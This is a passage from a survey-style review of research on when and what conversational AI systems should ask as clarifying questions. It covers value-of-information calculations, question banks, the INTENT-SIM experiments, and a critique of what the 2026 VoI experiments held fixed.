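In ClariQ's second stage, people talked to the best systems, which had to decide at each turn whether to answer or ask. The organisers expected that most entrants would need to generate text at this stage instead of retrieving it. Reusing recorded answers takes much less work than collecting new conversations. Aliannejadi and colleagues produced about 1.6 million artificial conversations with two or three questions by combining existing question-answer pairs, compared with the 499 three-turn conversations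 they collected with people.

### Making the value of a question computable

To calculate VoI, a system adds up the consequences of every possible answer to every candidate question. If questions and answers can be any sentence, there are far too many combinations to check. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) reduced the problem to ten questions and ten answers.

One project aimed to help people write clearer posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In its example, someone asks for help with a computer running Ubuntu but doesn't give the version. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the person can probably answer it and the answer will probably help. Asking for the make of the wifi card would be easy to answer but useless here, and asking whether the person has one exact version wouldn't help much if the answer were no.

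For each post, the system searches for the ten most similar posts in the dataset. The questions that readers asked about those posts become the candidate set, and the replies or edits that followed become the possible answers. The value of a question q for a post p is:

EVPI(q) = Σ P(a | p, q) U(p + a)

Here P(a | p, q) is the probability of answer a, and U(p + a) measures how complete the post would be with that answer added. The sum has only ten terms. Neural networks estimated both quantities after training on examples drawn from about 77,000 posts, each with a question and answer, on three computing sites.

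EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information, which in decision theory usually means the value of learning everything relevant. The formula is closer to the VoI of an ordinary question, but it omits the value of acting now and the cost of asking. These omissions don't affect the ranking if every question costs the same, but without those terms the formula can't be used to decide whether to ask at all.

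Ten experts helped test the rankings on 500 posts. Two of them read each post, picked the best of its ten candidate questions and marked any others that would be acceptable. The EVPI model's first choice was one of the experts' best questions 27.7% of the time, compared with 25.2% for a neural network that used the same information without the expected-value calculation and 17.5% for a random choice. The candidate set always included the question that a reader had asked about the post. When Rao and Daumé removed it, the differences between the neural methods were no longer statistically significant. The experiment shows that the calculation is practical with a small set of questions, but provides only weak evidence that the calculation picks better ones.

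Even with ten fixed options, there was rarely one correct choice. The two experts agreed on the best question only slightly more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.15), although each usually found the other's choice acceptable. A test that rewards only the original question would count many good choices as mistakes.

Templates can make the calculation manageable without a complete list of questions. In *Dialog Policy Learning for Joint Clarification and Active Learning Queries*, Padmakumar and Mooney (2020) studied a shopping assistant that identifies which clothing item a customer has in mind. The assistant's clarifying questions all ask whether the item has a certain attribute, such as "Would you like one which is pink?" The answer is yes or no, so calculating the EIG requires only the probability of each answer for each item. Padmakumar and Mooney chose this format partly because a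 user simulator struggles to answer open-ended questions. In earlier work, systems trained with such simulators often learned to ask easy questions that the simulator could answer reliably.

Researchers can also leave the questions open and limit what there is to find out. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) does this in Ask2Decide, a test in which an assistant makes a plan for someone who knows facts that the assistant does not. Choosing the plan is a mathematical optimisation problem, so a solver can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan. The assistant can word its questions freely, but each must concern a specific object. Dong and colleagues' guessing game has a similar advantage because its list of animals is fixed.

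These methods all need a defined goal. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) points out that value of information (VoI) does not directly apply when information may be worth having without a particular decision to make. Fixing the set of questions would not solve this, because there would still be no decision for the answers to improve.

### Using only approved wording

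In some fields, the wording of a question matters for safety. In *Adaptive Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Field Recovery*, Gui, Zandi and colleagues (2026) studied psychiatric intake, the interview in which a clinic collects a new patient's symptoms, history and circumstances. Clinicians advised them to restrict the system to real intake questions that professionals had vetted. A language model that writes its own questions might sometimes elicit more information, but it might also ask something unsafe, inappropriate or clinically misleading.

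The researchers gathered 812 items from the intake materials of a large psychiatry department and kept 655. In each interview, the system could ask up to 20 questions to establish ten yes/no facts about a patient. They compared three policies:

- The random policy picked any question that it had not yet asked.
- The form-based policy followed a fixed order drawn from published psychiatric guidelines, with safety questions near the start.
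- The adaptive policy gave GPT-4o a random draw of 40 questions at each turn, along with the conversation so far and a list of the facts still missing. GPT-4o then chose one question.

Language models also played the patients, using four invented case histories. Each patient appeared in five versions, one with their own style of talking and one for each combination of forthcoming or guarded with talkative or concise. Repeating each version five times made 100 interviews per policy. GPT-4o then read each transcript and extracted the facts.

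The random policy recovered 51.7% of the facts, the form-based policy 84.8% and the adaptive policy 95.4%. At least 98% of the extracted facts were correct under every policy, so the policies differed mainly in how many facts they recovered. With guarded, concise patients, the figures fell to 26.5%, 59.5% and 89.0%. These patients often avoided a question the first time. The form-based policy moved on to its next topic when this happened, whereas GPT-4o could choose another question on the same topic.

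All the questions came from the same bank, so better wording cannot explain GPT-4o's lead. Part of the lead may come from the list of missing facts, which gave GPT-4o exactly the items the researchers would score, while the form-based policy followed an order designed for a broader clinical interview. Gui and colleagues did not test a system that wrote its own questions, so their results do not show how much information the systems missed by using only approved wording.

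### Having an oracle write the questions

A question bank takes a lot of work to build and covers only the topics its authors chose. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) did without one by having an oracle supply a good question for each request. They divided clarification into three subtasks: deciding when to ask, deciding what to ask, and using the answer to respond correctly. Performance on each depends on the others, since a well-timed question doesn't help if it is badly written or the system cannot use the answer. They left the second subtask to the oracle and studied the other two.

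The oracle was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. For each ambiguous request, it received all the possible interpretations, wrote a question to distinguish them, and wrote the answer a user with each interpretation would give. If a user asks "Who won the US Open?", for example, the question might be "Which event?" and one answer might be "Women's singles". In the published version, Zhang and Choi (2025) explained that researchers had paid much less attention to when to ask than to how to generate good questions.

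They used three tasks. The first was answering factual questions from AmbigQA. The second was translating English sentences into French, where the right word for "trunk" depends on whether it means part of a car or a large box. The third was natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

With the oracle's question and answer, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 61.8% on the factual questions, from 50.0% to 85.8% on translation and from 41.7% to 45.9% on inference. A good question does not help a model that cannot do the task even when the request is clear. Meta's Llama 2 models improved on the factual questions and inference but got worse at translation, which Zhang and Choi attributed to too little multilingual training.

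They therefore defined "when to ask" as scoring each request by how much clarification would improve the response, rather than as detecting ambiguity. To do this, a system has to distinguish uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about the answer. If a model can't correctly name the winner of any US Open event, asking which event the user means won't help. Asking also helps little when one meaning dominates, as in "She's from Boston", where "Boston" rarely means Boston, Georgia.

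Zhang and Choi proposed a method called INTENT-SIM, which estimates uncertainty about the user's intent in four steps:

1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It generates ten answers to that question, as if it were the user.
3. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
4. The method calculates the entropy of the groups and uses it as the score.

In the illustration, 60% of the simulated answers for "There, on the trunk" refer to a car and 40% to a box, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% refer to awards won and 20% to nominations, which gives 0.72 bits. The method would ask about the trunk first because its entropy is higher.

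INTENT-SIM was compared with three other scores. Likelihood favours asking when the model assigns a low probability to its own answer. Self-Ask has the model judge whether it needs a follow-up question. Sample entropy measures how much the model's final answers differ across several samples.

The middle columns of the table show AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a request that clarification would improve than to one it would not. Random scoring would give 0.5. The last two columns show the share of the total possible gain that INTENT-SIM achieved when it could ask about only 10% or 30% of requests. Choosing requests at random would achieve 10% and 30% of the gain on average.

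| Task and model | Likelihood | Self-Ask | Sample entropy | INTENT-SIM | Gain from asking about 10% | Gain from asking about 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, GPT-3 | 0.547 | 0.371 | 0.531 | 0.512 | 13% | 24% |
| Inference, Llama 2 7B | 0.416 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.531 | 24% | 15% |
| Inference, Llama 2 13B | 0.526 | 0.462 | 0.525 | 0.544 | 14% | 32% |
| Factual questions, GPT-3 | 0.590 | 0.538 | 0.625 | 0.628 | 17% | 49% |
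| Factual questions, Llama 2 7B | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.532 | 0.501 | 6% | 26% |
| Factual questions, Llama 2 13B | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.552 | 0.570 | 11% | 37% |

INTENT-SIM had the highest AUROC in four of the six cases, and its lead was statistically significant in three of those. Its scores were still low, from 0.501 to 0.628. It did better than random selection in five cases when it could clarify 10% of requests, but in only three when it could clarify 30%. In the 2023 version, Zhang and Choi noted that ten simulated answers give only a coarse estimate of entropy, so many requests get the same score, especially those with low entropy. This makes it hard to rank requests beyond the most ambiguous few.

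The oracle supplied the same question and answer to a given request for every method, so poor questions cannot explain the low scores. Predicting when clarification would help was hard for these models, which are now old, even though the oracle always gave them a purpose-written question.

However, INTENT-SIM still depends on the model's ability to write questions, because the model writes one in the first step. If that question misses the ambiguity, the simulated answers will probably agree and the entropy will be low. The low entropy will then count against asking, even though a useful question was available from the oracle.

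### What can researchers hold fixed?

A question bank is one of several controls, and researchers often combine them. Qulac, for instance, fixes the questions, the possible intents and the answers. Researchers can also decide when clarification happens instead of leaving that to the system. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) forces clarification into long tasks to measure how its value depends on timing. The table lists the main ways to control the questions and answers.

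| What is fixed | What can still vary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question bank | Whether to ask and which question to choose | ClariQ, psychiatric intake |
| Slot templates | Whether to ask and which detail to ask about | NJFun's confirmations, the shopping assistant |
| Oracle-written questions | Whether to ask and how well the system uses the answer | The INTENT-SIM experiments |
| The generator | How the system chooses among the questions it generates, which may differ once conversations diverge | REVOIR and its EIG version |
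| The possible intents | The questions and their wording | The missing facts in Ask2Decide |
| The answer format | Which question to ask, with a known list of possible answers | The shopping assistant's yes/no questions |

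## What was held fixed in the 2026 value-of-information experiments?

Dong and colleagues make the most explicit case for fixing the questions. They tested the VoI rule on language models in a paper that appeared in January 2026 and again in July at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They wrote that they had predefined the questions to isolate the decision about when to ask. However, the prompts in the January version include instructions to write new questions, so it is unclear what the team held fixed.

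### The tasks and the competing policies

The main task was a version of Twenty Questions, in which a system identifies something by asking yes/no questions. The system had to guess one of 100 animals in some games, for a reward of 1, and diagnose one of 15 diseases in others, for a reward of 10. A good policy should therefore ask questions more readily in the disease games.

In the second task, the system saw which flights a user had chosen before and had to pick the best of three new ones. The third used WebShop, a simulated online shop. Dong and colleagues removed details from the shoppers' requests, so the system might have to ask for them.

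For the VoI policy, a language model estimates the probability of each possible intent and predicts how a user with that intent would answer each candidate question. In the animal game, it answers "yes", "no" or "maybe" for every animal on the list. The system then applies the one-step VoI rule to these estimates.

Dong and colleagues compared this policy with four others. One never asked questions. Another asked a fixed number, up to 20 about an animal, 10 about a disease and 4 in the other tasks. A third kept asking until the model's confidence reached 50%, 70% or 90%, and the last let the model decide when to answer. The models were Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which the results tables label GPT-4.

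### How well did the VoI policy do?

The table shows GPT-4's results on the animal and disease games. The VoI policy has two rows because the researchers ran it once with a penalty of 0.01 per question and once with 0.05. They then scored both runs at both penalties.

| Policy | Animals correct | Diseases correct | Questions per animal | Questions per disease | Score at 0.01 | Score at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
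| Never ask | 1% | 6% | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model decides | 68% | 53% | 17.80 | 6.25 | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| Up to 10 questions | 60% | 78% | 10 | 10 | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| Up to 15 questions | 77% | 78% | 15 | 10 | 13.90 | 7.50 |
| Up to 20 questions | 87% | 78% | 20 | 10 | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| 90% confidence | 59% | 65% | 8.48 | 6.49 | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| VoI, run at 0.01 | 76% | 78% | 11.80 | 8.07 | 14.14 | 9.10 |
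| VoI, run at 0.05 | 74% | 78% | 11.46 | 7.99 | 13.97 | 9.07 |

Each score is a total for ten animal games and one diagnosis. In the first VoI row, ten animal games at 76% are worth 7.6, and one diagnosis at 78% is worth 7.8. The system asks 10 × 11.80 + 8.07 = 126.07 questions, and a penalty of 0.01 each reduces the score to 15.4 − 1.26 = 14.14. The policy's lead of 2.65 over the best confidence threshold is therefore about 0.24 for each of the 11 conversations.

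VoI clearly beat the confidence thresholds, and at a penalty of 0.05 it also beat every fixed number of questions. With an average of 11.8 questions per animal, it was right almost as often as the fixed policy with 15 and much more often than the fixed policy with 10.

At a penalty of 0.01, though, the best policy was to ask 20 questions about every animal and ten about every disease. It scored 14.40, and all of its advantage came from the animals. The VoI policy stopped too early on animals. Going from 15 questions to 20 raised the fixed policy's accuracy on them by ten percentage points, worth 0.10 per game, and added a penalty of only 0.05. One-step lookahead could cause this early stopping.

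With GPT-4's VoI policy, the average number of questions per animal also barely changed when the penalty rose fivefold, falling from 11.80 to 11.46.

On the flight task, VoI had the best score with both models at both penalties, although the margins were small. With GPT-4, VoI scored 0.35 at a penalty of 0.01 and 0.25 at 0.05, while the best alternative scored 0.32 and 0.22. VoI had no advantage in the shop. At a penalty of 0.01 it tied with the best alternative for each model, and at 0.05 GPT-4 scored 0.52 with VoI and 0.54 when it never asked.

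### What happened when questions became expensive

Dong and colleagues also varied the penalty more widely, using Gemini on the animal and disease games. At each penalty, they compared VoI with the best of the other policies after trying nine settings.

| Penalty per question | Best other policy | Its score | VoI score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
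| 0.02 | 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5 questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0.00 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

According to the abstract, which is the same in both versions of the paper, VoI "consistently matches or exceeds the best manually-tuned baselines" and leads by up to 1.36 points in high-cost settings. That lead comes from the middle row, and VoI lost at the two higher penalties. The comparison is demanding because a designer would not normally know in advance which threshold or number of questions would work best. But never asking needs no tuning, and it beat VoI at a penalty of 0.20.

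The size of the lead is also uncertain. In the main results for the same model and task, VoI led letting the model decide by only 0.26 points at a penalty of 0.05 (4.05 to 3.79). But at a penalty of 0.01, the lead was larger in the main results than in the table above (1.42 points instead of 0.34). The two sets of figures probably come from separate runs, so the lead may vary considerably between runs.

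The loss to never asking is informative because it should not happen, on average, to a VoI policy with accurate beliefs and an accurate answer model. Such a policy asks only when VoI exceeds the penalty, and after the answer it can always act at once. Let W(b) be its expected final score when its belief is b. If it asks question q, then:

W(b) = Σ p(y | q, b) W(b_y) − c ≥ Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − c > V(b)

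The first inequality holds because the policy asks another question only when the expected gain is positive, so its expected score never falls below the value of acting. The second inequality is the rule for asking. One-step lookahead can make a system miss worthwhile questions, but it cannot explain why a system would ask so many questions that it does worse than guessing. Since the rewards were also known exactly in these games, the remaining explanations are bad luck in a limited sample or errors in the system's beliefs and predicted answers.

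Gemini's main results suggest that the animals were the problem. At a penalty of 0.05 per question, the VoI policy asked 4.2 questions per animal, for a total penalty of 0.21, and guessed right 15% of the time. Its net score was −0.06 per game, compared with 0.01 for guessing immediately. Its gains on the diagnoses were larger than this loss, but higher penalties would have made the loss on the animals much larger.

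At a penalty of 0.20 per question, no series of yes/no questions about the animals is worth asking if all 100 are equally likely. Identifying one takes about seven questions, for a total penalty of 1.40 against a reward of 1, and a shorter series would leave too many animals to choose from. Asking about the diseases would still be worthwhile, because four well-chosen questions could settle a diagnosis with a reward of 10 for a total penalty of 0.80. An accurate policy should therefore have done better than never asking, by guessing the animals and asking about the diseases.

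A worked example in the paper also suggests that the VoI estimates were inflated. After learning that the animal was a mammal, the system had 5% confidence in its best guess, an elephant, and estimated the VoI of another question at 0.26. A yes/no question can at most double the expected chance of a correct guess, here from 5% to 10%, so its VoI could not exceed 0.05. Allowing "maybe" as a third answer would raise the limit to 0.10. The confidence figure may have come from a separate prompt, but then the model's outputs implied incompatible beliefs about the animal.

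Overestimates like this may even have helped when the penalty for asking was low. With an exact one-step calculation, the system would never ask a first question about the animals. An inflated estimate leads it to ask that question and continue with a series that is worthwhile as a whole. At higher penalties, the same error makes it ask questions it should skip.

Dong and colleagues checked the models' calibration, meaning how closely their probabilities match how often they are right. They found the models "reasonably calibrated" on animals and less so on diseases, which they attributed to the complexity and noise of medical symptoms. The result on animals is compatible with the losses there, because they checked only the probability of the top guess, whereas VoI depends on the probabilities of all the alternatives and on the predicted answers. A system could correctly give the elephant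 a 5% probability and still badly misjudge how much the next answer will narrow down the rest.

Other evidence suggests that models judge their own progress poorly in this kind of game. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) the same recorded games of Twenty Questions and asked for a guess and a confidence level after each clue. The models guessed right 25% to 34% of the time, but their stated confidence was typically 80% to 90%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, calculated at successive stages of the games, was 48 to 68 percentage points.

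Confidence can also rise just because a conversation gets longer. In a similar game about cities, Zhang and colleagues replaced a clue with an empty exchange, such as asking whether the hint was valid. The smallest Llama model then raised the probability it gave its answer from 74% to 85%. A better method was to ask the model whether the clues ruled out every other answer. This cut the gap in Twenty Questions to 13 points for the larger Llama model, but the gap was still 46 points for the larger Qwen model.

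Dong and colleagues used different models, so these figures don't carry over directly, but they are relevant to the comparison with confidence thresholds. In the animal and disease games, the threshold policy relied on the model's own rating of its confidence from 1 to 100, the kind of estimate Zhang and colleagues found unreliable. The VoI policy used a probability for every possible intent. Some of its advantage may therefore come from a better estimate of uncertainty, and the threshold policy might do better with the same estimate.

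### Were the questions fixed?

In discussing the paper's limitations, Dong and colleagues say that they studied when to communicate, not what questions to generate, and that the available actions and clarifying questions were both predefined. They argue that controlling the quality of the questions lets them attribute the results to the decision rule. They call open-ended dialogue "an important next step" and suggest that others could build better question generators around the rule.

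The argument is sound if every policy had the same questions. But the algorithm in the January version calls a question generator. The prompt for the animal game reads, "Generate 5 yes/no questions that help identify the animal." The disease prompt also specifies five questions, each of which should roughly halve the remaining possibilities. For flights, the model has to write a multiple-choice question about one aspect of the user's preferences.

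The January paper does not make clear how this fits with the word "predefined". The researchers might have run the generator beforehand, saved its questions and given every policy the same bank, or they might have meant that they fixed only the number and format of the questions. The second seems more likely, because the prompts for animals and diseases include the user's previous answers, which a bank written beforehand could not take into account.

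Dong and colleagues clearly fixed the set of possible intents and the form of the answers, at least in the games. The system had the full lists of 100 animals and 15 diseases, and it had to predict only "yes" or "no", plus "maybe" for animals. These limits make VoI practical to calculate, but they don't ensure that two policies have equally good questions.

The competing policies' prompts suggest that their questions may have differed. In the animal game, the basic prompt calls for one question at a time and includes the list of possible animals, while the VoI prompt calls for five candidates and omits the list. If the researchers used these prompts during the games, the VoI policy had the advantage of choosing among five questions, but its question generator lacked the list that the other policies' generator had.

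With the fixed policy, Gemini identified 29% of the diseases after five questions per patient and 30% after ten. With the VoI policy at a penalty of 0.01, it identified 55% after an average of 7.6 questions. If both policies had asked the same questions in the same order, Gemini would have had fewer answers on average under the VoI policy than under the ten-question policy. Stopping at a better moment could then explain the difference only if the extra answers had made Gemini's diagnoses worse.

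Most of the gain probably came from asking better questions or interpreting the answers better. Better questions would be due to the policy if all policies chose from a shared bank, but partly due to the generator if each policy had its own. The control was meant to isolate the decision about when to ask, but the result does not isolate it in either case.

### Did earlier researchers fix the questions?

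Dong and colleagues say their predefined actions and questions are consistent with two earlier papers, but in both of those papers a language model wrote the questions during the conversation.

*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for asking informative questions in Twenty Questions, medical diagnosis and technical troubleshooting. In the main version, the system starts with a complete list of possible answers, such as 111 everyday things or five diseases. At each turn, a language model writes three candidate questions and, for each one, sorts the remaining possibilities by whether the answer would be yes or no. The system simulates what might follow, up to three questions deep, and chooses the question with the highest expected reward.

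The reward for a single question is a modified form of EIG. If p is the probability of a yes, and each possibility has a definite answer, the EIG equals the entropy of the answer, H(p). Hu and colleagues divide it by a term that penalises uneven splits:

R = H(p) / (1 + |p − (1 − p)| / 0.4)

A question that splits the possibilities evenly scores 1. A 70–30 split provides 0.88 bits but scores only 0.44. The penalty for uneven splits discourages the system from asking about one specific possibility while many remain.

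With GPT-4, this method identified 71.2% of the everyday things, compared with 50.5% when the researchers simply prompted the model to play. On the five diseases, it succeeded in 97.0% of cases, compared with 91.3% for simple prompting. Hu and colleagues also tested an open version in which the model had to propose the possible answers itself and revise them as it learned more. In that version, their method succeeded in 49.1% of the disease cases and simple prompting in 44.2%.

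Having the list therefore raised the success rate on this task by about 47 percentage points, while the method for choosing questions added only five or six. The list made much less difference with everyday things, where it raised the success rate of the paper's method from 55.3% to 71.2%. A system tested with a closed list of intents, as in the animal and disease games, may therefore do far better than it would without one.

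The second precedent, *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025), fixed even less. In its version of the animal game, the system could guess any animal. At each turn, a language model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far, wrote five yes/no questions and predicted the answer to each question for each animal. The system asked the question with the highest EIG, treating the 20 animals as equally likely. Kobalczyk and colleagues contrast their set-up with methods that choose from "a fixed pool".

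Kobalczyk and colleagues found that the model identified the right animal in fewer questions with this method than when it wrote a single question, or wrote five and chose one itself. The advantage was large with GPT-3.5 and much smaller with the more capable GPT-4o-mini. Weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities worked clearly worse than treating them as equally likely. They concluded that the model was biased towards certain animals, which would also distort a VoI calculation.

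The second experiment was in programming, where the system asks what a program should do with a particular input. It can predict the answers by running several candidate programs, so it doesn't need a language model to simulate them, and almost any output can be an answer. Choosing the question with the highest EIG again led to more accurate solutions, and the benefit was again smaller for more capable models.

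The table compares what the researchers supplied in each guessing game with what they left to the model.

| Study | Possible intents | Form of the answers | Candidate questions | When the system stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, main version | Complete list | Yes or no | Model writes three per turn | After a correct guess or 20 turns |
| Hu and colleagues, open version | Model proposes and revises them | Yes or no | Model writes three per turn | After a correct guess or 20 turns |
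| Kobalczyk and colleagues | Model lists 20 animals per turn | Yes or no | Model writes five per turn | After ten questions |
| Dong and colleagues | Complete list | Yes or no, plus "maybe" for animals | Described as predefined, but the prompts request five new ones | When no question is worth its penalty |

The main version of *Uncertainty of Thoughts* is a good precedent for a closed list of intents and a restricted form of answer. Neither paper is a precedent for using fixed questions to study when to ask, because neither tested that decision in the same sense. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* attached no penalty to a question. Kobalczyk and colleagues included a penalty in their formula but made it the same for every question, so it never affected which question their system chose, and they left when to stop to future research.

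Kobalczyk and colleagues used a different control: they kept the question generator the same. The EIG method and the version in which the model itself picked the question both started from five questions that the same model wrote in response to the same prompt. The two methods therefore differed only in how they chose among the questions, at least until their conversations diverged.

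## What does a fixed set of questions hide?

An experiment that gives every policy the same questions shows how the policies compare on those questions. The policies might rank differently if the questions were better or worse.

### Good questions can hide a weak policy

The Rochester assistant gives New York a probability of 0.6 and Minnesota 0.4. Choosing the right city scores 1, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Suppose one policy follows the VoI rule and another asks whenever its confidence is below 0.7, and each may ask only one question. If the question is "New York or Minnesota?" and the user always answers correctly, both policies ask and score 0.9.

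Now suppose the question is so confusing that the answer points to the right city only 60% of the time. An answer of "New York" raises the probability of New York to 0.69, so the assistant books New York, as it would have anyway. An answer of "Minnesota" lowers it to 0.5, a tie, so switching gains nothing. The assistant is right 60% of the time whether it follows the answer or ignores it, so the VoI is zero. The VoI policy acts at once and scores 0.6, while the threshold policy asks and scores 0.5.

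| How often the answer is right | VoI of the question | Score of VoI policy | Score of threshold policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The policies differ only when the answer is right less than 70% of the time, so a bank of good questions would show no difference between them. The limit of one question also keeps the difference small. If the threshold policy could repeat the 60% question, and errors in the answers were independent, it would ask about seven times on average before it was confident enough to act, and it would score about 0.06.

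Good questions can hide a poor answer model in the same way. A VoI policy that assumed every answer was right would ask the confusing question too and score 0.5, but if the question were clear, it would score as well as a policy with an accurate answer model.

Few experiments vary the quality of the questions while keeping the policies the same. Wang and Ai (2021), in *Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search*, came close by varying how much harm a bad question does. They used 3,762 conversations from a Microsoft support forum in which the helper had asked at least one clarifying question before answering. One model ranked possible answers, and another ranked possible questions, which included the real ones and others from unrelated conversations. A simulated user replied to the real questions, treated the rest as bad, and left after seeing too many bad ones.

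Every policy used the same two ranking models. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks. A conversation scores 1 if the right answer comes first in the final ranking, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, and 0 if the user leaves.

| Policy | User leaves at first bad question | User tolerates one | User tolerates two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.519 |
| Ask one question, then answer | 0.453 | 0.528 | 0.559 |
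| Decide from the conversation alone | 0.452 | 0.527 | 0.559 |
| Decide from the conversation and the best-ranked questions and answer | 0.544 | 0.562 | 0.578 |

Asking first did worse than answering immediately for the least tolerant users, but better for the others. The policy that considered the available questions did best in all three cases. Its advantage came mostly from the ranking scores, which estimate how well each question and answer fits the conversation. For the least tolerant users, the full policy scored 0.544, compared with 0.543 using the ranking scores alone and 0.488 without them. Bad questions from unrelated conversations are probably easier to recognise than plausible but useless ones, so deciding when to ask may be harder in real systems.

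Sengupta changed the question bank. Two language models, Qwen and GLM, each wrote 32 yes/no questions for identifying one of 111 everyday things. In a second round with four new banks and 188 things, looking three questions ahead still beat looking two ahead, by 3.7 and 4.5 percentage points for the two models, less than in the first round. The questions and the things to identify both changed, so either could explain the smaller advantage.

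### Meanings that no question covers

Whoever writes a question bank also decides which meanings a system can ask about. Suppose 10% of the people who ask for a hotel in Rochester mean the town in Kent, England. If the bank's only question is "New York or Minnesota?" and the assistant books whichever the user picks, the assistant is right at most 90% of the time and scores at most 0.8. "Which Rochester do you mean?" could score 0.9. But if the simulated users all want one of the two American cities, both questions score 0.9, and the test doesn't reveal that the bank leaves out Kent.

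Mo and colleagues argue that the size of the question bank limits what a system can do, and that a fixed bank cannot meet the complex needs of real users. This is their judgement rather than a measured result, but there is some evidence of how often a banked question misses what the user wants. Sekulić, Łajewska and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Usefulness of Clarifying Questions and Answers for Conversational Search*, labelled 150 exchanges from ClariQ by whether the question, the answer, both or neither contained information that would improve the search.

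| What was useful | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32% | A user looking for hobby stores is asked about opening hours and replies "No." |
| Answer only | 53% | A user interested in computer programming is asked about coding bootcamps and replies that they want to know about careers. |
| Question only | 11% | A user looking for a map of the USA is asked about US territories and replies "Yes." |
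| Both | 6% | A user who quotes "All men are created equal" is asked about the Declaration of Independence. |

The shares add up to 102%, so at least one is slightly off. Even so, the question contained something useful in only about one exchange in six. In the most common case, the exchange helped only because the user volunteered what they wanted. An experiment that allows only "yes" or "no" would lose this help. The person interested in programming careers would just say "No", which rules out one possibility but reveals little about the rest. If ten meanings were equally likely, that answer would raise the probability of each of the other nine from 10% to about 11%.

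ClariQ includes answers to many questions that a good policy would not ask, so these shares may make its questions look worse than they would in use. Sekulić and colleagues also tested a system on a different question bank, taken from a 2022 TREC competition. The system chose the question closest in meaning to the request. A classifier trained on their labels marked both the question and the answer as not useful in 35% of turns. On ClariQ, the classifier had agreed with the human labels 89% of the time. The system asked at every turn, even when the request was already clear, which probably increased the 35% figure.

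Adding these useless exchanges to the search lowered the measured quality of the top three results by 13% compared with not asking. Across all turns, however, leaving them out was not significantly better than including every exchange.

A question bank can also make a system look better at finding the user's meaning than it is. Aliannejadi and colleagues describe a user who types "Zurich zoo". The system asks whether the user wants the opening hours, and then whether they want to know how many elephants the zoo has, which is exactly what they want. The second question is relevant but unnatural, since nothing in the request suggests elephants. ClariQ's organisers therefore planned to have people rate relevance and naturalness separately in the stage with live users.

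A score based only on search results would give the elephant question full credit. Such questions can get into a question bank because its question writers look up a request's possible meanings beforehand, as Qulac's did. A system that generates its own questions has to identify those meanings itself.

### Questions that are vague or assume something false

Researchers usually edit their question banks. Sekulić and colleagues, for instance, automatically filtered out potentially misleading, unreliable and faulty questions before their system made its choice. This makes sense for comparing policies, but it removes the mistakes a question generator might make.

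One such mistake is asking too general a question. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding assistants with ambiguous instructions, describes assistants that noticed something was wrong but asked only "Can you provide more details?" Its user simulator gave no specific reply to questions like this. A real programmer might have explained what was missing, so the simulator may exaggerate the harm. But the programmer would have to work out what the assistant hadn't understood.

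Wording may matter even when a question is about the right thing. Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, warn that poorly formulated questions can frustrate and confuse users. They found that features such as a question's length and sentiment improved predictions of user satisfaction. According to Mo and colleagues, Rahmani and Wang's team concluded that specific, longer and more positive questions were more useful. These are associations, so they do not show that rewriting a question would make users happier with it.

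A question can also contain a false assumption. For example, the assistant might ask, "Do you want a hotel near the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, New York?" when the clinic's Rochester campus is in Minnesota. A patient who notices only the clinic's name might say yes, which would increase the assistant's confidence in the wrong city.

People make this kind of mistake when they ask about things they do not fully know. *CREPE* (2022) examines 50 questions that language-processing experts had asked about research papers and that were marked as unanswerable. Two had answers, and a quarter of the other 48 rested on a false assumption, because the expert lacked background knowledge or had missed a fact in the paper. False assumptions are probably much rarer among questions in general, since the sample contained only questions marked as unanswerable. None of the 50 were clarifying questions, but a system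 that asks about a user's plans is also asking about something it does not fully know.

### Answers that are unhelpful or wrong

Users can give wrong answers even to good questions. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), real users looked for a product by answering a system's questions. They answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and 66% to 84% of them found the system helpful. However, 12% to 17% of the answers contradicted the target product's description, though some of these may reflect poor descriptions rather than user mistakes. Some users also gave up because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant.

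Error rates like these can change whether a system should ask. If the Rochester assistant is 80% sure of New York and assumes that answers are always right, it estimates a VoI of 0.2, which exceeds the penalty of 0.1, so it asks. But if 12% to 17% of answers are wrong, the true VoI is 0.03 to 0.08, less than the penalty. Asking and trusting the answer then scores 0.73 to 0.78, whereas booking New York at once scores 0.8. An experiment with recorded answers that always match the user's intent would wrongly favour asking.

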